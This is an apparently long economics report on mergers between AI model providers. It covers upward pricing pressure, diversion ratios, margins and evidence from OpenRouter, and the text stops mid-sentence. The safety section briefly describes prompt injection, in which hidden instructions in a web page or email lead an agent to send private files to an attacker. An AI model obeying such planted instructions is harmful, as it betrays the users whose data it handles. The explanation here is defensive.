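# Mergers between AI model providers: effects on prices and safety investment

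## AI model providers, their customers and what a merger review asks

An AI model provider is a company that develops AI models and sells access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the best known. When two providers merge, customers have one fewer provider to choose from, and the two companies no longer compete with each other, which had helped keep their prices down. Economists have standard tools for estimating the effect on prices. The effect on safety is harder to estimate because buyers notice only some safety features, and much of the benefit of safety work goes to people who aren't customers.

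### Who sells models and who buys them

The models in this report are mostly large language models, which take in text (and often images) and produce text or computer code. Businesses usually use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send the model a request and receive an answer. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied this market in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, an online marketplace for models.

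Developers train the models. Hosts such as Together AI and Groq run clusters of computers and sell access to models that other companies developed. Aggregators sit between hosts and customers. OpenRouter, the leading aggregator, gives a customer a single connection to hundreds of models, can send each request to whichever seller is cheapest or fastest, and charges a fee of about 5%. Some companies do several of these jobs. Google competes with Anthropic by developing the Gemini models, but its cloud platform also sells Anthropic's Claude models.

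The number of firms that can sell a model depends mainly on whether its developer publishes the parameters, the trained numbers that determine how the model responds. If the developer keeps them private, the model is closed, and nobody else can sell it without a contract. Most closed models in the OpenRouter data had a single seller, and a few had three to five. If the developer publishes them, the model is open-weight, and any firm with enough processors can host it. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models had ten or more sellers each.

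The number of developers can overstate how much competition there is. Demirer and colleagues found 85 developers on OpenRouter by December 2025, but only ten of them developed closed models, the same number as in April. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 brief by the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises mostly wealthy countries on economic policy, lists 47 developers of language models for work such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Only eight developers offered the best performance available at some price point, up from two about three years earlier. A merger between two of those eight would remove more competition than the figure of 47 suggests, at least for customers who need the best models. Programmers on OpenRouter favour models near the frontier, but many customers don't need them, and most translation and role-play there is done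 with considerably weaker models.

Buyers include members of the public who use chatbots, app developers who build products on top of models, and makers of coding tools who pass model output on to programmers. Larger firms also connect models to their internal systems, often through a cloud platform they already use. Programming made up nearly half of recent use on OpenRouter, but start-ups and technology firms are heavily overrepresented among the site's customers, so programming's share of use in the wider economy is probably lower.

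### How providers charge

API customers pay by the token, a fragment of text that averages a little less than an English word. Providers quote prices per million tokens, and the price depends on the type of token. Input tokens, the text that the customer sends, are fairly cheap because the model processes them in a single pass. Output tokens cost more because the model generates them one after another. Some models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Demirer and colleagues rank those tokens as the most expensive. Providers steeply discount text that a customer sends repeatedly, such as standing instructions, once they have stored it.

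Two models with identical rates can therefore cost very different amounts per task. The OECD brief notes that AI agents, which carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision, use far more tokens per task than simpler tools, so the cost of using AI can rise while the price per token falls. This makes it harder to establish how a merger affected prices, because a provider could charge its customers more without changing its rates by releasing a model that uses more tokens for the same job.

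Most consumers and office workers either pay a flat monthly fee that covers use up to a limit or use a free version. A provider that wants to earn more from these users can raise the fee or tighten the limit, and a tighter limit is much harder to notice.

The largest customers negotiate contracts that may set volume discounts, a minimum spend, guaranteed availability and rules about data. The terms are usually confidential, so posted prices are an imperfect guide to what these customers pay. The posted price of a closed model also typically stays the same for as long as the model is on sale, so if a merger did raise prices, the increase might well appear only in the price of the next model.

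### Safety for customers and safety for everyone else

A provider can spend money on two different kinds of safety. Customer-facing safety means features that benefit the buyer, such as resistance to prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads it on a customer's behalf follows them, perhaps by sending private files to the attacker. Customer-facing safety also includes data protection. A hospital, for example, wants to know that nobody will keep its patient records or train a later model on them. Buyers also benefit when a provider prevents harmful errors, such as a coding agent deleting a live database.

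External safety is work that mainly benefits people who are not customers. Providers train models to refuse to help with biological weapons and add filters to catch requests that get past the training. They test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and they guard the parameters of their strongest models against theft because a thief could remove the refusals. A bank that uses a model to summarise contracts benefits very little from this work.

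None of it is free, and the bills take different forms:

- **Staff.** Defending against prompt injection takes people who attack the provider's own model and then build training examples from what worked. Guarding parameters takes security engineers, and the access rules they impose slow down the provider's other researchers.
- **Computing power.** A filter is often a second, smaller model that reads every request and every answer. That adds to the cost of each token sold, whereas the cost of a research team stays the same however much the provider sells.
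- **Delayed release.** Testing for dangerous abilities can hold a model back. By the OECD's account a model's place at the frontier lasts only a few months, so a delay of a few weeks could use up a good part of the time in which the model sells best.
- **Refused requests.** A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will also block some vaccine researchers, who may take their work to a rival.

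The two kinds of safety overlap, since a hijacked agent can harm its owner and also send fraudulent messages to strangers. The difference in who benefits still matters commercially. The OECD brief warns that cybersecurity, safety and operational risks could increasingly hold firms back from adopting AI, which implies that a provider can win sales by offering better customer-facing safety. A provider that gets better at preventing an epidemic has no such obvious reward, although regulation, legal liability and reputation may supply one.

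### Why providers might combine

The main reason is the cost of training. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides a developer's costs into a large fixed cost for the initial training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each area of use, and a low cost of running it for customers. This cost structure creates economies of scale, meaning that the average cost per token falls as the provider sells more. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes the same pattern.

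The fixed cost of training a model has grown very fast. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and a long-run trend in which such spending roughly tripled every year. If that trend continued for three more years, the computing power for a 2026 model would cost between $3 billion and $4 billion. This extrapolation could be well off, and such estimates usually leave out the trial runs before the final one.

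Suppose a provider spends $3 billion on training a model, charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 on serving them. The remaining $6 per million goes towards the training bill, so the provider must sell 500 trillion tokens to cover it. If a second provider has the same costs and prices, the two spend $6 billion on training between them. A merged company could train one model for both sets of customers and save $3 billion. But it can save that money only by dropping one of the two models, and a competition authority may see that loss as the harm. The saving also does not change the $4 cost of serving each additional million tokens, which influences the price more than a training bill the company has already paid.

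Sharing computing power could lower the $4 as well. Demand for a model rises and falls through the day, and a provider needs enough processors for the busiest hour. Two providers whose peaks come at different times need fewer processors in total if they share them. Access to processors is also a reason to merge. The OECD brief puts the capital spending of the five largest American technology firms at $400 billion in 2025, with considerably more to come in 2026, and few independent developers can raise that much.

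Talent pulls in the same direction. Korinek and Vipra argue that researchers prefer employers who have the computing power for cutting-edge work. A developer that falls behind on processors is then likely to lose people too, and selling the company to a richer one is a way out. (Some large technology companies have hired most of a start-up's staff and left the company itself behind.)

All this tends to reduce the number of providers, but the effect is easy to overstate. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had one of the three top-ranked models within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter the market. It is less clear whether that holds at 2026 costs. The OECD brief reports that the leading model keeps changing, but predicts that the structural risks to competition will intensify.

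### What competition authorities have to decide

Merger control is the legal procedure through which a competition authority reviews a merger and can allow it, attach conditions or try to stop it. For large deals the review normally comes before closing, because it is difficult to separate two companies once they have combined their staff and systems. The legal tests are short:

- **United States.** Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another* (2024), forbids acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly".
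- **European Union.** The merger regulation of the European Union (2004) provides for control of mergers that "may significantly impede effective competition" in the common market or a substantial part of it.
- **United Kingdom.** The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must decide whether a merger has led, or may be expected to lead, to a substantial lessening of competition in a British market.

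From January 2027, the European Commission will apply its merger test under newly adopted guidelines that put more emphasis on innovation, The Brussels Times reported in *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* (2026).

The CMA's *Merger Assessment Guidelines* (2026) set no threshold, in market share or number of remaining competitors, for when a loss of competition in Britain counts as "substantial". They do describe mergers to which the authority is more likely to object. One is a merger that involves the market leader and cuts the number of significant competitors from four to three. Another is a merger of close competitors in a market where products differ, which fairly describes a merger between two leading AI model providers.

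A horizontal merger joins firms that sell substitutes at the same level of the supply chain, such as two AI model providers. A vertical merger joins firms at different levels, such as a provider and a chip maker. The usual worry about vertical mergers is that the merged firm will cut rivals off from something they need. Most of the CMA's cases are horizontal. In AI, a single deal can easily be both. If a cloud company that develops its own models buys another developer, it removes a competitor and also gains control of a product that other cloud companies sell.

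Horizontal mergers can do harm in two ways. The first is what economists call a unilateral effect. Suppose a railway station has several cafés, two of them side by side. If one of the two raises the price of a coffee, some of its customers go next door, and the fear of losing them keeps the price down. If one owner buys both, those customers still pay the same owner, so a price rise that used to lose money may become profitable. The effect is unilateral because the owner needs no understanding with the station's other cafés. The second is a coordinated effect. With fewer owners left, all of them may find it easier to keep prices high together, each expecting the others to do the same, even if they never speak. Posted API prices would help AI model providers watch one another's pricing, while confidential discounts and frequent new models would make this harder.

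Unilateral effects can extend beyond price. The owner of both cafés also has less reason to keep the kitchens clean if cleanliness had helped each café win customers from the other. The CMA's guidelines list worse quality and weaker innovation alongside higher prices as possible harms, and their concept of quality includes the privacy of people who use digital services. Customer-facing safety fits that concept fairly well, but external safety fits less well because the guidelines describe the purpose of merger control as protecting consumers, and most of the people external safety protects are not consumers of the product.

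For a merger of two AI model providers, the question is whether losing one rival weakens the pressure to keep prices low and safety high, and whether anyone can measure by how much. The CMA normally does not quantify the expected loss of competition, and a specialist tribunal has confirmed that British law does not require it to. Instead, the CMA often relies on the merging firms' economic incentives. In the café case, the incentive depends on how many of the customers who leave one café go next door and how much the owner earns on each coffee they buy there, both of which an authority can try to estimate.

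## How a merger of close substitutes raises prices

The café owner's incentive depends on two numbers, which economists call the diversion ratio and the margin. The diversion ratio is the share of sales lost after a price rise that the merger partner gains. The margin is the price minus the cost of one more unit. Their product measures the merger's upward pressure on the price. How far the price then moves depends on how customers would react to further increases, which is much harder to measure.

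### A price rise before and after the merger

Two hypothetical AI model providers, Firm A and Firm B, each charge $10 per million tokens. Each additional million costs $4 to serve, which leaves a margin of $6. When either firm raises its price, 30% of the sales it loses go to the other, so the diversion ratio is 0.3. The remaining 70% go to other providers or disappear because customers use less AI. These are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates.

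Suppose that every hour Firm A sells 1,000 lots of a million tokens at $10 a lot, and that it would lose 100 lots if it raised its price by 60 cents. It would earn 60 cents more on each of the 900 lots it kept, a gain of $540, but give up $6 on each of the 100 lots it lost, or $600. The price rise would leave Firm A $60 an hour worse off, so it keeps the price at $10.

Now suppose the two firms merge. Of the 100 lost lots, 30 go to Firm B's model, where the merged company earns $6 on each. That recovers $180, so the same price rise now makes the company $120 an hour better off.

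The $180 comes to $1.80 for each of the 100 lots that Firm A's model lost. This $1.80 is the upward pricing pressure (UPP) from the merger.

### The profit condition behind UPP

The same reasoning works for any pair of substitutes. Write p, c and q for price, incremental cost and quantity, followed by a letter for the firm. Before fixed costs, the merged company's profit is

(pA − cA) × qA + (pB − cB) × qB

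Suppose the company raises the price of Firm A's model slightly and leaves the other price alone. Let L stand for the sales that Firm A's model loses per dollar of price increase, and D for the diversion ratio, so that Firm B's model gains D × L. Per dollar of increase, profit changes by

qA − L × (pA − cA) + D × L × (pB − cB)

Here qA is the extra revenue from customers who stay, L × (pA − cA) is the margin lost on customers who leave, and D × L × (pB − cB) is the margin that the partner's model earns on the customers it catches. An independent Firm A ignores the partner's margin and sets its price where the gain from customers who stay equals the loss from those who leave. (In the example, that means 1,000 = L × 6, so Firm A loses about 167 lots per dollar, or 100 lots for 60 cents.) The merged company keeps raising the price until the whole expression is zero. Dividing by L and rearranging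 gives

pA − [cA + D × (pB − cB)] = qA / L

An independent firm's condition is identical except that it lacks the term with D. The merged company therefore prices Firm A's model as if each sale cost an additional D × (pB − cB). If the merger also lowers the cost of serving Firm A's customers, that pushes the other way, and the net change is

UPP = D × (pB − cB) − cost saving

With no cost saving, UPP is 0.3 × $6 = $1.80, and the company behaves as if its serving cost had risen from $4 to $5.80. The gross upward pricing pressure index (GUPPI), which excludes cost savings, is this $1.80 divided by the product's own price, or 18%. When the two products' prices are equal, GUPPI is the diversion ratio times the margin as a share of price, here 0.3 × 60%.

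Economists developed this analysis over about fifteen years. Diversion ratios have been the main measure of substitution between products since a 1996 article by Carl Shapiro, according to Koh (2025), in *Merger Analysis with Latent Price*. Werden (1996), in *A Robust Test for Consumer Welfare Enhancing Mergers among Sellers of Differentiated Products*, calculated how large a cost saving would offset a merger's harm. Farrell and Shapiro (2008, final version 2010), in *Antitrust Evaluation of Horizontal Mergers*, turned these ideas into a test that authorities could use. They describe the extra cost as an internal tax. If headquarters charged each division for the business it took from the other, the two divisions could set their own prices and the merged firm would still earn the highest possible profit.

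Upward pricing pressure (UPP) was designed to let an authority start with how many customers move between the two merging products. An American merger case usually starts with a court deciding which products belong to the market and then looking at market shares. When the organic grocery chains Whole Foods and Wild Oats announced a merger in 2007, Whole Foods's own projections indicated that if a nearby Wild Oats closed, most of its customers would switch to Whole Foods. The trial court still had to choose between a market of organic supermarkets, in which the merger was obviously harmful, and a market of all supermarkets, in which it was obviously harmless. It rejected the narrow market, and the government had to appeal. A merger case between AI providers could similarly depend on whether a court accepts frontier coding models as a separate market.

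Real providers sell several models. If Firm B had a large model and two smaller ones, the authority would multiply each model's diversion ratio by its margin and add the results. For flat monthly plans the natural unit is a subscriber, and Farrell and Shapiro suggest that an authority can use the margin per customer in such cases. On a chatbot plan that margin is the fee minus the cost of the customer's use, so a tighter usage limit raises it much as a higher fee would.

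### How large a cost saving would have to be

Suppose the merger lets the two firms pool their processors and cuts the cost of serving a million tokens by 10%, from $4 to $3.60. UPP then falls from $1.80 to $1.40. By this measure, the cost would have to fall by 45%, to $2.20, before the pressure disappeared.

Even that is too optimistic. If Firm B's serving cost falls as well, every sale that moves to Firm B's model becomes more valuable to the merged company, and the incentive to raise Firm A's price grows. Werden's calculation takes this feedback into account. For two identical firms, the necessary saving as a share of incremental cost is

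[D / (1 − D)] × [m / (1 − m)]

where m is the margin as a share of price. In the example it comes to 64%, so the serving cost would have to fall from $4 to about $1.43. The result requires no assumption about the shape of the demand curve. It describes a merger that leaves prices where they are, so it makes no difference how customers would have reacted to other prices.

A 64% saving is a lot to expect from sharing processors. The general fall in token prices doesn't help the merging firms' case, because an authority should credit only savings that the firms could not have made separately. The biggest saving, from cancelling a duplicate $3 billion training run, does not enter the formula because training is a fixed cost.

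### From pressure to price

How much a UPP of $1.80 raises the price depends on pass-through, the fraction of a cost increase that ends up in the price. Pass-through depends on the curvature of demand, so the price may not rise by $1.80.

If demand is linear, every additional dollar drives away the same number of sales. Those sales are a growing fraction of what is left, so customers become more sensitive as the price climbs, which restrains the company. For a merger of two identical firms, the increase as a share of the old price is

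mD / (2(1 − D))

In the example, this gives an increase of about 13%, to a new price of $11.29. *Unilateral effects of mergers with general linear demand* (Hausman, Moresi and Rainey, 2011) derives the version for firms that differ from each other. Under its formula, Firm A's price would rise by half of GUPPI, or 9%, if Firm B's price stayed at $10. But the merged company raises both prices, and raising one makes it more profitable to raise the other, which accounts for the remaining four percentage points.

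The company's hourly profit per model rises only slightly, from $6,000 to about $6,190, while customers lose roughly $1,190 per model, counting the higher price and the tokens they stop buying. Most of the roughly $1,000 difference between the customers' loss and the company's gain is the margin on sales that the company no longer makes. With the 10% cost saving of 40 cents, the price would be $11.09 instead of $11.29, so customers would receive half of the saving.

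The alternative that economists often use is constant elasticity, under which a 1% price increase always loses the same percentage of sales, however high the price already is. Nothing restrains the company as it goes up, and the formula becomes

mD / (1 − m − D)

For Firms A and B this gives 180%, or a price of $28. Both calculations use the same prices, costs and diversion ratio, and differ only in the assumed customer response to prices nobody has charged yet.

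For two identical firms with a 60% margin, the results change with the diversion ratio as follows:

| Diversion ratio | GUPPI | Price rise, linear demand | Price rise, constant elasticity | Cost saving that would offset the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 3% | 20% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 7.5% | 60% | 38% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 13% | 180% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 24% | 20% | no finite price | 100% |

Under constant elasticity, a diversion ratio of 0.4 gives no sensible answer, since the merged company would want to raise its price without limit. This is a good reason not to treat the 180% as a serious forecast either. The two formulas give such different results because margins are high. Under linear demand, a single firm passes on half of a cost increase, whatever its margin. Under constant elasticity, it passes on the cost increase multiplied by the ratio of price to cost, which is 2.5 at a price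 of $10 and a cost of $4. If only one firm's costs rose by $1.80, it would raise its price by 90 cents under linear demand and by $4.50 under constant elasticity.

The problem also arises in analyses of real cases. Farrell and Shapiro cite a simulation of the proposed merger of MCI and Sprint, two American telephone companies, in which the predicted price effect was more than seven times as large with constant-elasticity demand as with linear demand.

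Linear demand is the more cautious choice, because most other demand curves economists use imply higher pass-through. But even with linear demand, pass-through can be higher than the formula suggests. *Linear Demand Systems are Consistent with Discrete Choice* (Rodrigues, 2026) shows that the demand curve kinks when higher prices make some customers give up a product entirely, and that pass-through can then exceed one half, or even one. Something like this could happen with AI models if a price rise drove out hobbyists and small developers and left mainly firms that care less about price.

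All of these percentages compare the price after the merger with the price customers would have paid without the merger. If token prices are falling anyway, a 13% increase could show up as a smaller price cut on the next model.

### Why UPP is a screen and not a forecast

Farrell and Shapiro propose using UPP to identify mergers that deserve a closer look. They argue that the direction of a price change is much easier to predict than its size. In the standard model, each firm sets its own price to maximise profit. If UPP is positive for both products after allowing for cost savings, both prices rise in this model for any reasonable demand curve. The size of the rise depends on the curvature of demand, and an authority rarely has good evidence about that at the start of an investigation.

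The economist Richard Schmalensee disagreed. He wanted authorities to rank mergers by the price rise that linear demand would imply, because customers care about prices, and he argued that the initial pressure on prices does not reveal how far they will rise. Farrell and Shapiro (2010), in *Upward Pricing Pressure and Critical Loss Analysis*, argued that more pressure generally leads to a larger price rise, though there are exceptions. They also pointed out that the two proposals are similar, since both multiply a diversion ratio by a margin. The choice between them probably matters little for deciding which AI mergers to investigate, but it would matter a great deal if someone presented the 13% in court as a prediction.

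An analyst who still needs a rough number can use GUPPI as the predicted price rise, which is 18% for Firms A and B. Koh cites simulations by other economists in which this shortcut came reasonably close, and in which estimating pass-through from the wrong model could be less accurate. These simulations don't show how well the shortcut predicts price rises after real mergers.

### Merger simulation

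A full merger simulation replaces the formulas with a model of the whole industry. The analyst chooses a demand system and adjusts it until it reproduces the prices and sales from before the merger. The analyst then changes the ownership so that one company maximises the combined profit of both products, and solves for the new price of every product, including those of rivals, since rivals may change their prices in response. The method can also handle firms of different sizes.

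Merger simulation does not solve the problem of demand curvature, because the analyst usually determines the curvature by choosing the demand system, and the merging firms can hire an expert who chooses a different one. In 2008, Farrell and Shapiro knew of no judge who had accepted a simulation as the primary evidence of harm.

Demand is especially hard to estimate for AI models because the posted prices of closed models rarely change while the model stays the same. An analyst would mostly be comparing different models at different prices, and would have to work out how much of the difference in sales came from quality rather than price.

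### When prices are hard to observe

Providers charge different token rates and give confidential discounts, so an authority may know a provider's API revenue but be unable to determine its price. Koh, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), shows how to calculate GUPPI and the offsetting cost saving from revenues, margins and revenue diversion ratios. A revenue diversion ratio is the revenue that product B gains when product A's price rises, as a fraction of the revenue that product A loses.

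The revenue diversion ratio can be very different from the ordinary diversion ratio. When Firm A raises its price slightly, its revenue falls by much less than its sales do, because the customers who stay pay more. The revenue that Firm B gains is therefore a large fraction of the revenue that Firm A loses. In the running example, the revenue diversion ratio is 0.75, although only 30% of the lost sales go to Firm B. Using 0.75 in the ordinary formula would give a GUPPI of 45% instead of 18%. For single-product firms with equal prices, Koh's correction amounts to multiplying the revenue diversion ratio by one minus Firm A's margin. Here that is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, which is the ordinary diversion ratio.

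Koh applied the method to the proposed merger of Staples and Office Depot, two American office-supply chains. The merger failed in 2016 after an FTC challenge. The case covered so many small items that a single price index would have been hard to construct. Every version of the calculation predicted either substantial harm or a need for large cost savings. Koh also applied the method to thousands of shops in the 2015 merger of the supermarket chains Albertsons and Safeway, and found that selling 168 shops, as the FTC required, significantly reduced the harm to consumers.

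The correction depends on firms currently charging their most profitable price. If a provider deliberately charged less now to win customers for later, Koh's method would give a wrong estimate of how sensitive its customers are to price.

### When customers negotiate

Large customers negotiate their prices, so a merger does not impose a single price rise on all of them. Their protection is the offer they would accept if talks with their preferred provider broke down.

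Suppose a bank wants a model to review contracts. Firm A's model is worth $2 more to the bank per million tokens than Firm B's, and $5 more than Firm C's, the next best. Serving the bank costs each firm $4 per million tokens. If the bank has the firms bid against one another until the losers will go no lower, Firm B offers $4 and Firm A wins at $6. After Firms A and B merge, the best competing offer is Firm C's $4, and the merged company can win at $9. The $3 increase is how much more the bank valued Firm B's model than Firm C's.

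A bank with more bargaining power would do better. If the bank and the winning provider split the gain from dealing with each other equally, the price would be $5 before the merger and $6.50 after. Either way, the merger hurts the bank by removing its second-best offer. If Firm C had been the runner-up, the merger would not have changed the bank's price.

Farrell and Shapiro adapt UPP to such markets by redefining the diversion ratio as the share of Firm A's contracts in which the customer ranked Firm B second. A ratio of 0.3 means that the merger could raise prices on about 30% of Firm A's contracts, whereas a rise in a posted price would affect every customer who pays it.

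Authorities can often get records of past bids. Such records existed when Oracle bought PeopleSoft, a rival maker of personnel and accounting software for large organisations. The two were often among the leading bidders and their margins were very high, so Farrell and Shapiro think the merger would probably have failed their test. The US Justice Department sued to stop the merger and lost because the court did not accept the department's definition of the market.

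### Rivals, entry and false alarms

The simple formulas hold rivals' prices fixed. When the merged company raises its prices, rivals gain customers and can charge more themselves, so they are usually more likely to raise their prices than to undercut the merged company, as merging firms often argue they would. Hausman and colleagues note that ignoring rivals' price increases makes the predicted price rise too small, while ignoring the chance that rivals redesign their products makes it too large.

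If providers already avoid price cuts because they expect others to match them, a merger eliminates less competition. Farrell and Shapiro accept this in principle but would still apply the ordinary test first, because competition that is weak now could recover unless a merger permanently removes it.

The objection that rivals will redesign their products is more serious for AI models than for most products. New models arrive every few months, so a provider that sees two coding specialists merge can aim its next model at programmers. But far fewer providers have the processors and staff to do this at the frontier, and a merger between two of them reduces that number further. Entry by new firms is limited in a similar way. xAI caught up quickly, but training a leading model was much cheaper then. An authority would want evidence that a particular rival has the means and a reason to compete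 with the merged firm.

Critics also say that UPP flags too many mergers. When the price of one substitute rises, some of its customers switch to the other, so any merger between the sellers of two substitutes has a positive GUPPI. Scheffman, a business-school professor, and Simons, an antitrust lawyer, accepted that individual mergers of competing brands may raise prices. But they argued that neither theory nor evidence supports a general presumption that such mergers cause harm when there are no offsetting efficiencies (Scheffman and Simons 2010).

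Farrell and Shapiro propose crediting every merger with some cost saving without asking for proof, much as a tax authority allows a standard deduction. If the credit is 10% of incremental cost, the figure they use as an illustration, two identical firms with a margin of one third of the price fail the test only if the diversion ratio is above 20%. With a margin of one half, the limit is 10%. Firms that fail can still defend the merger by showing that their costs will fall further or that a rival will step in.

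This answer works less well with margins as high as those in the running example, because the credit is a share of cost and cost is only 40% of the price. Firms A and B would fail the test at any diversion ratio above about 7%, so almost any pair of providers with customers in common would fail. Farrell and Shapiro also consider a more lenient version, in which a merger fails only if it would probably raise the price by some significant amount. If that amount is 5% and pass-through is one half, the limit on the diversion ratio for Firms A and B rises to 23%. This looks like the more useful screen for products with such high margins, though a merger with a diversion ratio of 30% would still fail it.

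UPP can also miss harmful mergers. Farrell and Shapiro give the example of two petrol stations that compete so fiercely that their margins are only 10%. Even if 80% of the customers who left one went to the other, the merger would pass the test with a 10% cost credit. Yet if all the other stations were far away, the price could jump. A merger between two AI model providers in a price war would look just as harmless. Measuring the margin properly would partly fix this. If a sale today also brings in revenue later, the margin should include that revenue, because leaving it out makes UPP too low.

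### Who pays for the increase

Many API customers are app developers who build the model into other products and often pass the cost on to others. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) modelled a foreign monopolist that sells AI to such firms. The monopolist can charge a usage fee per unit, like a price per token, and an access fee that each firm pays once regardless of use. A minimum annual commitment works partly like an access fee.

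A higher usage fee raises app developers' cost of producing each unit. In the model, each developer marks up its costs by a constant percentage, so its customers pay more than the full increase. With a 25% markup, the $1.29 rise from the linear calculation would add about $1.61 to an app's price for every million tokens it uses.

An access fee raises a firm's fixed cost but not its unit costs. Firms enter until nobody makes a profit, so a higher fixed cost means fewer firms. If the fee doubled each firm's fixed cost and incomes stayed the same, half the firms would disappear. The remaining firms would charge the same prices, but customers would have half as many products to choose from. If demand is such that firms charge a 25% markup, that loss of variety is as bad for customers as a 19% rise in every price.

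A merger that leaves several strong providers would do less damage than the monopoly in the model. The model also assumes that the provider's profits leave the country, which makes the national loss larger than it would be in the United States. But Athey and Scott Morton find that if a regulator caps one fee, the monopolist raises the other to compensate, and this probably holds in milder cases too. A merged provider that promised to hold its price per token could raise its minimum commitments instead, and small app developers would suffer most because they spread the commitment over fewer tokens.

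## How closely AI models substitute for one another, and what margins they earn

There is little evidence on actual diversion ratios and margins in AI, but it roughly matches the 0.3 and 60% assumed for Firms A and B. Usage data from one marketplace imply a diversion ratio of about 0.28 between two large providers of closed models, and Anthropic's gross margin on running its models reportedly exceeds 70%. Puzzlingly, the usage data also suggest that providers charge less than the price that would maximize their current profit.

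### Market shares, surveys and sales records

An authority can estimate the diversion ratio from market shares, customers' stated second choices, the firms' records of won and lost contracts, a statistical model of demand, or what customers switch to when a product disappears from sale. Each method is hard to apply to AI models.

Market shares are the quickest. The usual assumption is that departing customers spread over the remaining products in proportion to their shares, so that

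D = share of B / (1 − share of A)

On OpenRouter, the formula's estimate of diversion would change every few months. Demirer and colleagues report that during 2025 the largest developer's share of tokens ranged from about 25% to 50%, and the second-largest developer's from 15% to 30%. Depending on the week, the formula could put diversion from the largest to the second-largest between 0.2 and 0.6. The leading developer also changed. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google had just over 40% by the middle, and xAI took a large share from both in late August. None of the ten leading models in December had been on sale in February.

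Market shares also depend on what is counted. A cheap or free model can process many tokens and bring in very little revenue. A provider's share of all tokens doesn't show its share of a particular kind of work. Within each of programming, health and marketing, usage on OpenRouter was about as concentrated as if two or three equal firms had split it, which is much more concentrated than usage across the whole marketplace.

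Asking customers is a more direct way to measure substitution. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users of chat assistants in late 2025 and asked paying subscribers how they would respond to a 25% price rise. Of 69 people who paid for ChatGPT, 30 said they would keep their plan, 15 would move to a cheaper one, 14 would switch to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI tools. So 58% of the 24 who would leave ChatGPT would go to a competitor.

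Respondents were not asked which rival they would switch to, but they did report past switches. Eighteen had switched their main assistant from ChatGPT to Gemini, and 11 from ChatGPT to Claude. Gemini received roughly 40% of all switches from ChatGPT, which would put the diversion ratio from ChatGPT to Gemini at about a quarter. The samples are small and drawn largely from Reddit, so this estimate is little more than an illustration of the method.

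The 15 people who would have moved to a cheaper plan are a complication, because OpenAI would keep them as customers but earn less from them. People who leave for a rival's free plan pose a similar problem, because the rival gains a user but no margin. About half of the ChatGPT users in the survey and 93% of the DeepSeek users were on free plans. To be useful in a merger case, a survey would have to ask which product people would move to and what they would pay for it.

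In win-loss records, a provider's sales staff note which rival they beat or lost to for each contract. These records suit large negotiated deals, but they miss customers who sign up on a website without speaking to a salesperson. They also miss customers who keep their contract but send half their requests to another provider.

Website traffic is a poor replacement for such records. Greider's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that’s causing ChatGPT to lose out*, a sponsored article from the data firm Sensor Tower, reports that 3.2% of the traffic leaving ChatGPT's website over a recent thirty-day period went to Claude's. This is not a diversion ratio, because the other 97% includes whatever else people do online after closing ChatGPT, and someone who opens Claude next may well be paying for both.

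### What happened when new models came out

Model releases also provide evidence on substitution, because use of an old model should fall when a close substitute arrives. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) examined three releases from early 2025. Demirer and colleagues, including Fradkin, extended the work to six releases on OpenRouter and two on Azure. For each OpenRouter release, they plotted use of the new model and its five most popular competitors over the twenty days before and after launch.

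When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Claude 4 Sonnet later displaced Claude 3.7 in the same way. The release of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, did not visibly reduce use of other models and seems to have added new usage. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 also seems to have added new usage. It gained a huge share within a week, while use of Claude 4 Sonnet, then perhaps the leading coding model, continued on its earlier trend. The effect of Gemini 2.5 Pro was less clear. Use of Claude 3.7 and a DeepSeek model levelled off as use of Gemini 2.5 Pro grew, but without any break at the launch date.

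These results are only weak evidence that customers rarely move between providers, or that a merger of two providers would hardly matter. Usage on OpenRouter was growing so fast that a rival could lose a good deal of business and still see its usage rise. Twenty days is also a short time for a company that has to test a new model before relying on it. And Grok Code Fast 1 was free in Roo Code, a popular coding tool, so some of its use was probably work that nobody would have paid for.

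Launch data also contain little information about where users would go if Claude's price rose. The people who quickly adopt a new Claude model are mostly people who already liked Claude, while those who would leave over a price rise are the ones least attached to it.

The launches do show that models are not interchangeable. Fradkin notes that in spring 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60% on a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73%, yet Claude was still used more. Customers evidently valued something the benchmark did not measure, perhaps Claude's style or how well it worked with their coding tools. A provider with customers like these can charge well above cost even when it doesn't have the best model.

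### Estimating demand when prices do not move

Demand is hard to estimate when posted prices barely change. In the OpenRouter data for August 2025 to February 2026, only 0.02% of the variation in prices came from changes in individual models' prices over time. The rest came from fixed price differences between models.

In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis at New York University, Lisk (2026) partly got around this problem by sorting each provider's models into up to three tiers (flagship, balanced and value) and treating each tier as one product. A tier's average price changes when the provider adds a model or customers shift between models in the tier, so this grouping raised the share of price variation that occurs over time from 0.02% to about 23%. The resulting dataset covers 20 products over 27 weeks and draws on 53 models from 11 providers.

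The demand model is a nested logit. In a plain logit model, customers who leave a product spread over all the alternatives in proportion to market share. A nested logit puts the products into groups and lets customers prefer to stay within a group. Lisk used two groups, open-weight models and closed ones, and estimated

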